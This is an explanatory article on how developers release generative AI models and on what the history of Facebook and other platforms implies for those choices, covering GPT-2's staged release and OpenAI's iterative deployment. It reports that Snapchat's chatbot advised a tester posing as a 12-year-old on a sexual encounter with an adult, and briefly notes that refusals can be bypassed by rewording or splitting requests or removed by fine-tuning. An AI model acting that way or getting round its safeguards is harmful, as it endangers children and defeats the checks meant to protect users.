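# Release decisions for powerful generative AI and the precedent of social media platforms

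## What a release decision is and how past platforms enter it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in answer to a request, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. A release decision is a developer's choice of who may use such a system, in what form, when and under what conditions. The developer can keep a new model for its own staff, admit selected users, open a website to the public, or publish the underlying files for anyone to download. Developers mostly make this choice alone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to put regulators in charge of who gets access, describes the main existing schemes as a developer's decisions about its own interface.

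Arguments about release rely heavily on the history of social media, especially Facebook. It helps to know what a developer gives away in each kind of release before judging whether that history is a good guide.

### Models and weights

A generative model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Further training of the finished network, known as fine-tuning, costs far less. Developers use it to make the model better at particular tasks and to make it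 refuse harmful requests.

The weights contain what the model has learned, so a person with a copy of them can use the model without paying to train it. That person can run it on private machines, where the developer can't see how it is used, and can fine-tune it again to draft medical notes, work in a minority language, or undo its trained refusals.

When a model is offered as a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests and receive only the answers. The developer can filter requests and answers, log what people ask, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or shut the service down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set downloadable weights apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run the model locally, no way to rescind access, and no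 way to monitor use.

The contrast is a little less stark in practice. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a dangerous one, which stops many casual wrongdoers but not a determined person who finds another copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful answers from hosted models, despite their safeguards, by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The host can respond to such tricks after discovering them.

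### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, provides the usual classification of release options. It has six levels, and Solaiman used it to sort the generative systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. One level involves an application programming interface (API), through which other software can send requests to the model.

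| Level | Who can use the model | Who can study it | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's staff, or only some of them | The same staff; outsiders see only what the developer shows them | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | More people, or the same people with stronger versions, at each step | Selected partners at first, then more outsiders | All later steps, but no weights already published |
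| Hosted | The public or approved users, through an app or website | Outsiders, by entering requests and reading the answers | The model, its filters, any account, the whole service |
| Cloud or API | Programmers, and the customers of what they build | Outsiders, with automated tests and sometimes with fine-tuning | The model, its filters, any customer's access, the number of requests |
| Downloadable | Anyone who has the files and suitable hardware | Outsiders, down to the weights, but often without the training data | Future versions, but no copy already downloaded |
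| Fully open | Anyone with suitable hardware | Outsiders, including the training data and code | Future versions, but no copy already downloaded |

Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were fully closed when Solaiman wrote. Outsiders could judge such systems only from samples the developer had picked. If a developer shows only animals and human silhouettes, outsiders cannot check for bias in pictures of people. GPT-J, a language model from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, was fully open, and EleutherAI also published the training data.

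Hosted access lets far more people probe a model, though only through its inputs and outputs. It also lets the developer withdraw access. Meta took down a public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation. An API permits more systematic study than a demonstration. OpenAI offered several versions of its language model GPT-3 through an API without disclosing which size each one was, and researchers inferred the sizes by running standard tests.

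Staged release fits awkwardly among the other levels because it is a schedule for widening access, while the others are levels of access at which such a schedule can end. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, and today anyone can download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar levels but leaves out staged release, which it treats as a precaution on the way to wide availability. A schedule can also fail, as it did when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

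A developer must also decide whether to vet users, which Solaiman calls gating. Hosted, API and downloadable models can all be gated. The developer can cancel a user's access to a hosted model, but an approved researcher can pass a downloadable model's files to a colleague, and the developer may never find out. Solaiman still considers gating a useful but unreliable barrier.

Sources also differ on what counts as "fully open". Solaiman puts BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, in that category, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it one level lower because its licence forbids certain uses. Many people also call models such as Meta's Llama "open source", though "open-weight" is more exact because their weights are public but their training code is not.

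Each move towards openness generally makes outside scrutiny easier and control harder. Most of these changes are gradual, as the word "gradient" suggests, but a developer loses all ability to withdraw a model when it goes from API access to downloadable weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the release channel carefully before that point, and notes that gradual opening lets developers and defenders monitor uptake at each step.

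### Available and accessible

The six levels record what a developer has made available, but not how many people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability from accessibility and divides accessibility into resourcing (whether a person can pay for the computers), technical usability (whether they have the skill, or an interface that makes skill unnecessary) and utility (whether the model does something useful for them, for example in the right language).

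By their resourcing figures, a user running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At the original precision, and with the longest inputs the model accepts, the user needed 12 chips, which cost about $300,000 before servers and electricity. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights but sold access to the model for $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $30 per million of output, so for most people the closed model was more accessible. Smaller models narrow the gap. A compact version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion weights, ran on a personal computer.

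This makes it harder to rank releases by danger. A well-designed chat window lets people with little technical skill use a closed model, including people with malicious aims, and Solaiman and colleagues cite malicious code that people generated with early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Publishing weights helps most those who have or can rent hardware and expertise. Supporting more languages also serves new users, but some of them live in regions where few people monitor misuse, and here Solaiman and colleagues point to the monitoring failures of social media companies.

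### Three platform cases

In 2017 a military crackdown in Myanmar drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a persecuted minority, into Bangladesh. Jamieson and Whittaker (2018) reported in *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'* that UN investigators called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". Facebook's product policy manager, Warofka (2018), conceded on the company's behalf in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite offline violence.

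The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-backed Russian organisation, ran accounts on American social media around the 2016 US presidential election to sow discord and influence the result, according to the US Senate Intelligence Committee in *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019). Courthouse News reported that the material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook.

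Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it, through an outside researcher's app. The affair became public in 2018. Digiday's *Lessons for AI from the ad-tech era* describes it as the moment when data privacy became a priority for many people, and discusses what AI companies should do earlier this time.

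The cases involved different problems, so a release rule that would have helped in one might have done nothing in another. In Myanmar, the worry was incitement on a platform that was the whole internet for most users. The Russian campaign used covert accounts, and Cambridge Analytica exploited the data that Facebook let outside software collect.

### The argument from precedent

People who cite these cases often move quickly from the harm to the lesson. For example, Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* names five attributes of social media that harmed society (advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation), finds all five in AI, and concludes that governments should regulate AI before it is too late. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, cite Myanmar and foreign election campaigns and ask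 AI companies for detailed content rules and outside expertise. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions.

Neither essay is mainly about who should get a model and when. For the platform record to bear on a release decision, the argument needs four premises:

1. A harm occurred.
2. The way the company released the platform caused the harm or made it worse.
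3. Generative AI shares the feature of the platform that was responsible.
4. A different kind of release would have prevented the harm.

Harm indisputably occurred in Myanmar. In the election case, the campaign is well documented, but the number of people it reached does not show that it changed anyone's vote.

Causation is harder to establish. Even the UN investigators, who criticized Facebook severely, wrote that the extent to which posts had led to real-world violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". It is also hard to say what counts as a platform's release. Facebook grew country by country and had no single launch comparable to the publication of a model. Critics of its decisions may mean its expansion into Myanmar, the small number of staff it had who could read posts there, or the design of the software that selected which posts to show.

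*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two technologies on 21 features. They match on 12, including personalisation, opaque algorithms and the need to moderate content. They differ on nine; for instance, a chatbot does not connect users to one another or serve an endless stream of posts. Appel calls the analogy imperfect but useful, which is fair for regulating content. The count is little help for release decisions, however, because they depend on whether generative AI shares the particular feature that made social media harmful. If that feature was thin moderation, the comparison holds up well. It is weaker if the harm came from pushing posts to millions of people, because a model that only writes text does not distribute it. Solaiman and colleagues observe that distribution limits the impact of AI-generated disinformation. Appel's comparison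 also draws on hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model on a private computer is less like a platform, because no company records what the user does.

It is hard to show that a different release would have prevented the harm if people could have used a similar model instead. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Other developers' open-weight models performed about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have denied little to anyone who could use those models. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models lag the best closed ones by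 only several months.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this point mathematically. Suppose a developer withholds a model and each group of outsiders looks for a substitute, such as a rival's release or a stolen copy. If a group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). On average, that is also the fraction of the model's usefulness that immediate release would add for the group at that date. Commey assumes baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release would then have added about 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and about 50% for the defenders. Opportunists with almost no prospect of a substitute would gain nearly all of it. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since misuse by opportunists or an irreversible loss may outweigh the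 defenders' gain. But the analysis implies that anyone who claims a restriction would have prevented harm has to specify whom it would have delayed and for how long.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing decisions about openness on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, and explicitly not on ideology or precedent. Most of the disagreement about the precedent, though, is over which premises to accept. A person who accepts all four has a reason to hold a model back or release it under tighter control. Someone who doubts that Facebook's expansion caused the violence, or that a chatbot resembles a news feed, will draw much less from the same history. Others may accept the harm, its cause and the resemblance but still favour early or open release because they think withholding a model would not have prevented the harm.

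## The case for holding back until safeguards exist

Some people who accept the argument from precedent conclude that developers should keep powerful models away from the general public until working safeguards exist. They think social media companies did things in the wrong order. The platforms gained a mass audience first, and rules, moderators and privacy laws came later, when any change had become difficult.

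Evins (2025), who dealt with governments for Twitter and Meta, recalls in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution* that attempts at regulation came too late because the platforms were already "too big, too embedded, too essential". Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, gives privacy as an example in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Where countries passed strong privacy laws at all, they did so long after companies had built their businesses on personal data, and targeted advertising has survived even the European Union's strict rules.

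Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) write in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* that everyone now knows the downside of social media, but too many institutions depend on it for anyone to put it right. They use the word "entangled" for this condition.

A developer could respond to this history by withholding a new model or by releasing it under the kind of rules that platforms escaped in their early years. Most writers who cite social media as a precedent favor release under such rules.

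### Five features of social media

In a 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders examine the parallels between social media and AI, giving a history and a forecast for each of the five attributes.

Advertising became the internet's business model partly by accident, because websites had no easy way to collect tiny payments and users expected things to be free. A platform funded by ads has to keep people looking at it, so it puts engagement ahead of other aims. Schneier and Sanders expect AI companies to put ads into chatbot conversations, where users will struggle to tell whether the chatbot names a product because it is a good answer or because the manufacturer paid. Belli notes that OpenAI now shows ads to some ChatGPT users. An ad beside a conversation is less insidious, though, than a paid recommendation disguised as advice.

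Social media platforms surveilled their users because they had to convince advertisers that they could aim ads at individuals. Schneier and Sanders cite a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies tracking each Facebook user's activity on Facebook's behalf. They think a personal AI assistant would need to know even more about its user, who would probably trust it as a friend. Belli adds that chatbot users state their wishes outright, along with medical details and secrets, whereas social media platforms have to infer what people want from their behaviour. For instance, a platform might show a vet's ads to someone who looks at a lot of dog pictures.

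Virality on social media let any user suddenly reach millions of people, and platforms favoured whatever people were most likely to click on and share, which was often outrageous or false. Schneier and Sanders expect AI to make falsehoods cheaper to produce and also to run the fake accounts that spread them. They cite a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts, apparently operated with ChatGPT, that Indiana University researchers uncovered. In this case AI supplies the posts, but they still spread through an existing social media platform.

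People stayed on social media platforms they disliked because they could not take their friends with them and could not easily take their posts and photos. An AI assistant that has spent years learning someone's habits would be just as hard to replace, or harder if the person has become attached to it.

The last feature is monopoly. Platforms first served users well, then exploited them for the benefit of business customers, and finally kept most of the value for themselves. Schneier and Sanders saw the same cycle starting at OpenAI, which reached a valuation of about $90 billion within a year of ChatGPT's launch and then opened a store where customers could sell their own versions of its software. This forecast looks weaker than the one about advertising, because open-weight models have stayed only months behind the best closed ones.

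Schneier and Sanders's essay is a poor source for an argument against publishing weights. Four of these five features come from how a company runs a service and earns money from it. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer sees no ads, sends no data to the developer and can switch to another model at will. Only virality gets worse, since nobody can monitor what a downloaded model writes. Schneier and Sanders propose limits on which products may contain AI, disclosure of training data and of models still in development, fines, antitrust enforcement, rules on advertising, and government-built AI, but they do not ask anyone to withhold models. They welcome the spread of open-source AI in 2023 as proof that corporations need not control AI.

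### Rules for models already in use

Carozza and Nossel also take release for granted and ask how companies should run their products afterward. Meta publishes about 80 pages of standards for posts on its social networks, but its policy for Meta AI was just over three pages long in late 2025, and OpenAI's guidelines were little more than 1,000 words long. A short ban on "disinformation" leaves open most of the cases that moderators have argued about for years. Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to false or hateful answers, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. They want companies to bring in extra human experts during a war or disaster. They also expect companies to foresee and disclose risks, as EU law requires, and to consult outsiders from more than one part of the world. OpenAI offered its products in over 150 countries, but everyone on its mental health council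 was based in North America except one Briton.

They belong to a body that Meta created, so they have some stake in the idea that such oversight works. Their account of social media's history is also more hopeful than Evins's. They argue that scandals forced companies to take safety seriously, and that automated systems now remove incitement and deception more accurately than before. If they are right, late safeguards still do some good, and companies learned to build them partly by running the platforms. That supports regulating early but gives little reason to delay release.

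Other former insiders mostly ask for rules too. Belli wants the law to define what "safe" means, as EU food law does, so that companies no longer choose their own definition. Evins, now a partner at a consultancy, recommends testing and audits before AI goes into critical systems such as power grids. This would hold back certain uses but leave the model itself available. Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's like button, calls for regulation of AI in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (2026), but expects companies to find ways around it unless the public gains more say over what the economy rewards.

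Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team, called in September 2026 for a slowdown in AI development, arguing that the industry was repeating the mistakes of social media at the expense of children. But according to Claims Journal's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026), the immediate steps he proposed concern products that are already public: stronger age checks at OpenAI and Anthropic, a switch to turn off AI answers in Google's search engine, and independent ratings modelled on car crash tests. Google replied that parents can already block a child's access to its search engine, and OpenAI said it looks at behaviour as well as stated age to identify minors. Siegel runs a research institute whose backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

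A slowdown in development differs from a delay in release because it would make stronger models arrive later even inside the laboratory. People can also want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to social media. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported in 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the AI leaders who supported pacing the advance of AI capabilities.

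### Harris and Raskin's argument for slower deployment

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used the example of social media to argue for holding models back. They co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that studies how commercial incentives shape technology, and were behind the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT appeared, they gave a talk that has since had 3.6 million views, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*.

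Harris and Raskin call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because recommender systems decide what billions of people see. Companies competed for attention and engineers told their software to maximise engagement, which led to addiction, polarisation and fake news that nobody had intended. Any company that left this race on its own would have lost users to its rivals. Meanwhile, teenagers without an account became outcasts, journalists came to depend on Twitter, and politicians fought elections online, so regulation got harder every year.

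They regard generative AI as the second contact and expect a new race, in which companies compete to become a user's closest companion. By their figures, it was also spreading faster than social media had, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook and two and a half for Instagram. Snapchat had just put a chatbot at the top of its users' lists of friends. Raskin tested it by posing as a girl about to turn 13 who was going away with a man 18 years older, and the chatbot suggested candles and music for the first time they had sex.

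They proposed to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models while allowing research to continue. They argued that the public should presume such systems unsafe until their makers show otherwise, as it does with drugs and aircraft. They also relayed two proposals from people they had consulted, who suggested that developers check who their customers are before giving them a new model and pay for the damage if a model leaks. A language model that Meta had intended for researchers had leaked to the website 4chan within days.

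The talk took a clear position on release but didn't say how long the delay should last or what evidence would end it. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the essay Harris and Raskin wrote with Harari the same month had no specific ideas for regulation either. Both treat it as settled that social media caused polarisation and weakened democracy, but researchers still dispute this.

The Center for Humane Technology's current programme is more detailed and puts less weight on delay. It still wants companies to test products before they reach billions of people, and it still puts the burden of proof on the builder. *The AI Roadmap* adds independent oversight, a duty of care towards the public and international limits. In the center's 2026 podcast *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, Harris and Raskin talk mostly about liability laws, elections and consumer boycotts. Their closest proposal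 to a release rule is that nobody should put AI into sensitive infrastructure unless they can verify that it is controllable. In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026), Harris said that pressure from the public and Congress could bring the rival companies together.

Harris is also encouraged by recent lawsuits against social media companies and by countries banning children from the platforms, which seemed impossible 13 years earlier. These developments are in tension with the 2023 warning, because they mean people can still restrain an entangled technology. But the response took more than a decade, and a generation of children grew up in the meantime.

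### What a developer would have to show

The view implies that a developer should not release a model widely until it has shown that specific safeguards work. None of these authors states this criterion in full. A usable version would have to name the harm, the safeguard against it, a test with a pass mark, and someone to judge the result.

Snapchat's chatbot shows how holding back a release until safeguards exist could work. The harm is that the chatbot encourages a child to go along with an adult who is grooming them. The safeguard is training the chatbot to recognise grooming and direct the child to help. Before launch, testers could pose as children in several hundred such conversations, and an outside body could set the highest failure rate allowed for release.

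The same test would prove much less about an open-weight release, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguard. The developer would have to show that the model does little harm even without its trained refusals. That may be impossible for a model with dangerous abilities, in which case the criterion amounts to a ban on publishing the weights.

### Harms that nobody foresees

A developer cannot test a safeguard against a harm that no one has thought of. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Advocates of holding back stress the difficulty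 of acting late, and their critics reply that waiting teaches a developer little about how people will use a product.

The history of the like button supports the critics. Rosenstein hoped the button would help friends connect, and a safety review at its launch would probably have found nothing wrong. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle a case about social media addiction by paying $17 billion and no longer showing minors how many likes they get.

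Harris answers that incentives make the direction of harm predictable, though not its details. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he quotes the investor Charlie Munger, "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome." A company that earns money from attention will turn its features into ways of holding attention, which is also how Rosenstein explains what happened to the like button. Harris claims too much when he says that everything he and his colleagues predicted about social media came true, since he is judging his own predictions. But the 2023 forecast of a race for intimacy has held up rather well. In December 2025, Carozza and Nossel wrote that wrongful-death suits over chatbots were making news almost weekly, including one by the family of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot from Character.AI.

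A forecast of this kind can help a regulator decide where to look, but it doesn't set a standard that a product must meet. Ordinary testing can reveal some harms without a forecast. Raskin found the fault in Snapchat's chatbot by chatting with it, and Snapchat's own staff could have done the same before launch. Testing is far less likely to reveal harms that build up over years across a population, such as a change in how teenagers compare themselves with one another. The criterion is therefore reasonable for faults that show up in a conversation, but it can do little about slow social change.

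Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. This counts against publishing weights when their effects are uncertain and seems to favour hosted access, though hosting alone does not keep a service easy to correct. Facebook always ran on the company's own computers, and its engineers could have altered or removed any feature overnight, but users' habits and the company's revenue made it hard to change. A hosted chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could become just as hard to withdraw.

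### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release also withholds its benefits. Harris and Raskin accept this, and expect AI to produce medical discoveries that would not otherwise happen. Harris replies that there is an "asymmetry" because a cancer drug cannot stop an engineered pathogen that wipes out humanity, but the pathogen would make the drug irrelevant. The argument is sound for harms on that scale, but social media caused no comparable harm, so its history cannot show that such a harm is likely. For lesser harms, such as bad advice or addictive design, a developer or regulator still has to weigh the damage a delay prevents against the benefits it postpones.

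Developers who hold back may also fall behind rivals who do not. In 2023 Harris and Raskin responded to the worry about losing to China by arguing that reckless deployment would weaken American democracy from within. They also said that the Chinese government was keeping language models from its public because it could not control what they wrote, and that Chinese developers were learning from American open-source models, so slower releases in the United States would slow them down as well. The last two arguments are weaker now, since Chinese companies offer chatbots to the public and publish strong models of their own, such as DeepSeek's R1.

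A single developer that holds back a model mainly delays people who have no substitute for it, as Commey's calculation suggests, and may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Harris and Raskin said from the start that no company could stop the race alone and that the players would have to negotiate an agreement. Within one country, a law can remove much of the disadvantage of holding back by binding every developer at once. The criterion therefore makes more sense as a rule for a whole industry than as advice to one company.

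## The case for releasing early and in stages

Some people who accept that social media did harm conclude that AI developers should release models early and in small steps rather than hold them back. They think a developer can't find out how people will use a model while it stays in the laboratory, and that releasing in steps lets the developer fix faults before too many people depend on the product. OpenAI is the best-known advocate of this approach and first released a model in steps in 2019.

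### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue almost any opening a user gave it, and the text stayed coherent for a page or more, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) that it would withhold the full model and publish a version about 8% of the size.

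OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away private information such as passwords). It noted that political groups were already using fake accounts and organised teams of trolls. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision, added that people had never relied so heavily on social media as a source of truth.

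The company knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give everyone time to discuss the consequences. In May it announced a plan it called staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each.

| Month in 2019 | Version published | What else OpenAI did or learned |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Withheld the full model, its training data and its training code |
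| May | 355 million | Published samples of text from all four sizes and gave selected partners the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | Had by now spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for text written by GPT-2 |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could generate coherent text with each model size, whether anyone was misusing the small version, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version.

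Partners studied the larger models in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, with a human choosing among the samples as a propagandist would. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In a later Cornell survey, credibility scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and tried this with four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism.

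Detection worked less well than OpenAI had hoped. In August it estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. If such a detector also misjudged 5% of human writing, a website with a million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, compared with 1,000 at 99.9% accuracy.

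OpenAI published the full model anyway. It argued that the model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's, that the weights would help people build detectors, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of spam and phishing. Other developers had released larger models since August, which removed much of the reason for waiting. OpenAI had still kept to its schedule because it wanted to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

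OpenAI's staged release has weaknesses as an example. OpenAI could not see how people used the published versions and admitted that it could not know about every threat, so the absence of reported misuse was only modest evidence of safety. It could cancel the next release, but it could not take back a version it had already published. Finally, a developer who compares each version only with the previous one can approve a large change through a series of small ones. OpenAI compared the full model with the version just before it and found a gain in credibility of 0.19 points, but the gain over the version from May was 0.84 points.

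OpenAI had also never said what would make it stop the staged release. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but it didn't say which findings or how much misuse. If OpenAI had treated its own estimate for detectors as a condition for release, the November release would not have met it.

Outsiders disagreed about whether the staged release of GPT-2 had been worthwhile. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model as a recent graduate, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staging achieved little because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director,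 said that a field with no historical examples of handling high-stakes research had to create its own.

### From smaller models to fewer users

Developers now use "staged release" mostly to mean giving the same model to more and more people, whereas with GPT-2 everyone got a weak version first and a strong one later. When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own computers, admitted a small group of programmers to a private test, and dropped the waiting list once it felt able to detect misuse. Today the first users are usually the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research in sealed-off computer environments, internal deployment under close monitoring, and external deployment.

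Releasing a hosted model to a few users first is easier to monitor and reverse than publishing a smaller model first. But those users get the model at full strength, whereas a smaller model limits what anyone can do with it. Restricting the number of users therefore offers little protection if one of them could cause a disaster.

Stages have no standard length. Solaiman writes that serious research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Developers must also decide who gets early access. A developer may choose testers who resemble its own staff and so miss some uses, and testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during the staged release and suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who takes part.

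### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general policy iterative deployment. The company releases successive models early, learns from how people use each one, and applies the lessons to the next. It explained its reasoning in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could prepare only by rehearsing, and would have to treat weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

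The policy is supposed to improve safety in two ways. The first is by revealing harms that tests miss, and the best evidence for this comes from GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for disinformation. It capped the length of GPT-3's answers because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk. Meanwhile, it stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

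OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Still, it was reporting that its own forecasts had been wrong, and it is hard to see how more laboratory work would have revealed what spammers wanted. But the lesson depended on OpenAI hosting the models. OpenAI similarly told the US government that it could cut off groups that used its models to help with hacking only because those groups did not have the weights.

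The other purpose is to let society adapt. If models improve a little at a time, people and institutions can adjust to each model before a stronger one arrives. For instance, a bank that encounters crude imitations of its customers' voices could stop relying on voice checks before anyone can make convincing imitations, if it has enough time. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iteration works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's models would always differ so little from their predecessors.

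OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of releasing the model itself.

### Was the caution over GPT-2 excessive?

In the same 2025 statement, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking and wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution". The blogger thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that an earlier wording called the caution "disproportionate".

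Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and rejected this account. He said the company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, an approach it now called iterative deployment, and that none of its caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. Nolan reports that Brundage worried the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern, so that the company would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

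Brundage is right about the history. In its 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI gave spam, fake news and impersonation as reasons for caution and did not mention a sudden leap to general intelligence. OpenAI is right that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody knew that in February 2019, and the releases were partly a way of finding out. thezvi makes this argument too, but wrongly adds that OpenAI could still turn the model off during the test, which was true of GPT-3 but not of published copies of GPT-2.

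OpenAI has since changed its tone again. In September 2026 it quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution", and it promised to work for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

### Facebook also learned from use

Critics of iterative deployment reply that Facebook also launched products, watched what happened and made corrections. Axios' *Sam Altman is starting to look a lot like Mark Zuckerberg* lists the apologies that followed. Zuckerberg apologised in 2006 for how Facebook had launched its news feed, in 2007 for an advertising scheme called Beacon, and in 2011 for lax privacy settings. He apologised in 2017 for Facebook's part in spreading misinformation during the 2016 election, in 2018 for Cambridge Analytica, and in 2024 to the families of children whom Meta's apps had harmed.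 Each time the company continued with its plans, and its profits and user numbers grew.

These corrections came after the harm. Facebook did not admit its failings in Myanmar until 2018, the year after the crackdown on the Rohingya. However much Facebook contributed to the violence, what it learned from people's use of the platform did not lead it to act in time.

Subramaniam Vincent, who studies journalism and media ethics at Santa Clara University, told Axios that rapid iteration began as a method for engineers and middle managers to solve specific technical problems before users' needs changed. He thinks it is the wrong method for executives whose decisions have much higher stakes. Facebook learned a great deal from its users, mostly about what kept them on the site.

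The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects to the policy itself in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, an article in The Hill. Altman told a developers' conference in 2023 that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to deal with AI's safety problems. Mizrahi replies that releasing a product repeatedly does nothing to fix it, and that nobody would accept such a statement from a drug company. Before selling a treatment, drug makers must test it on volunteers who have given informed consent and show that it is safe and effective.

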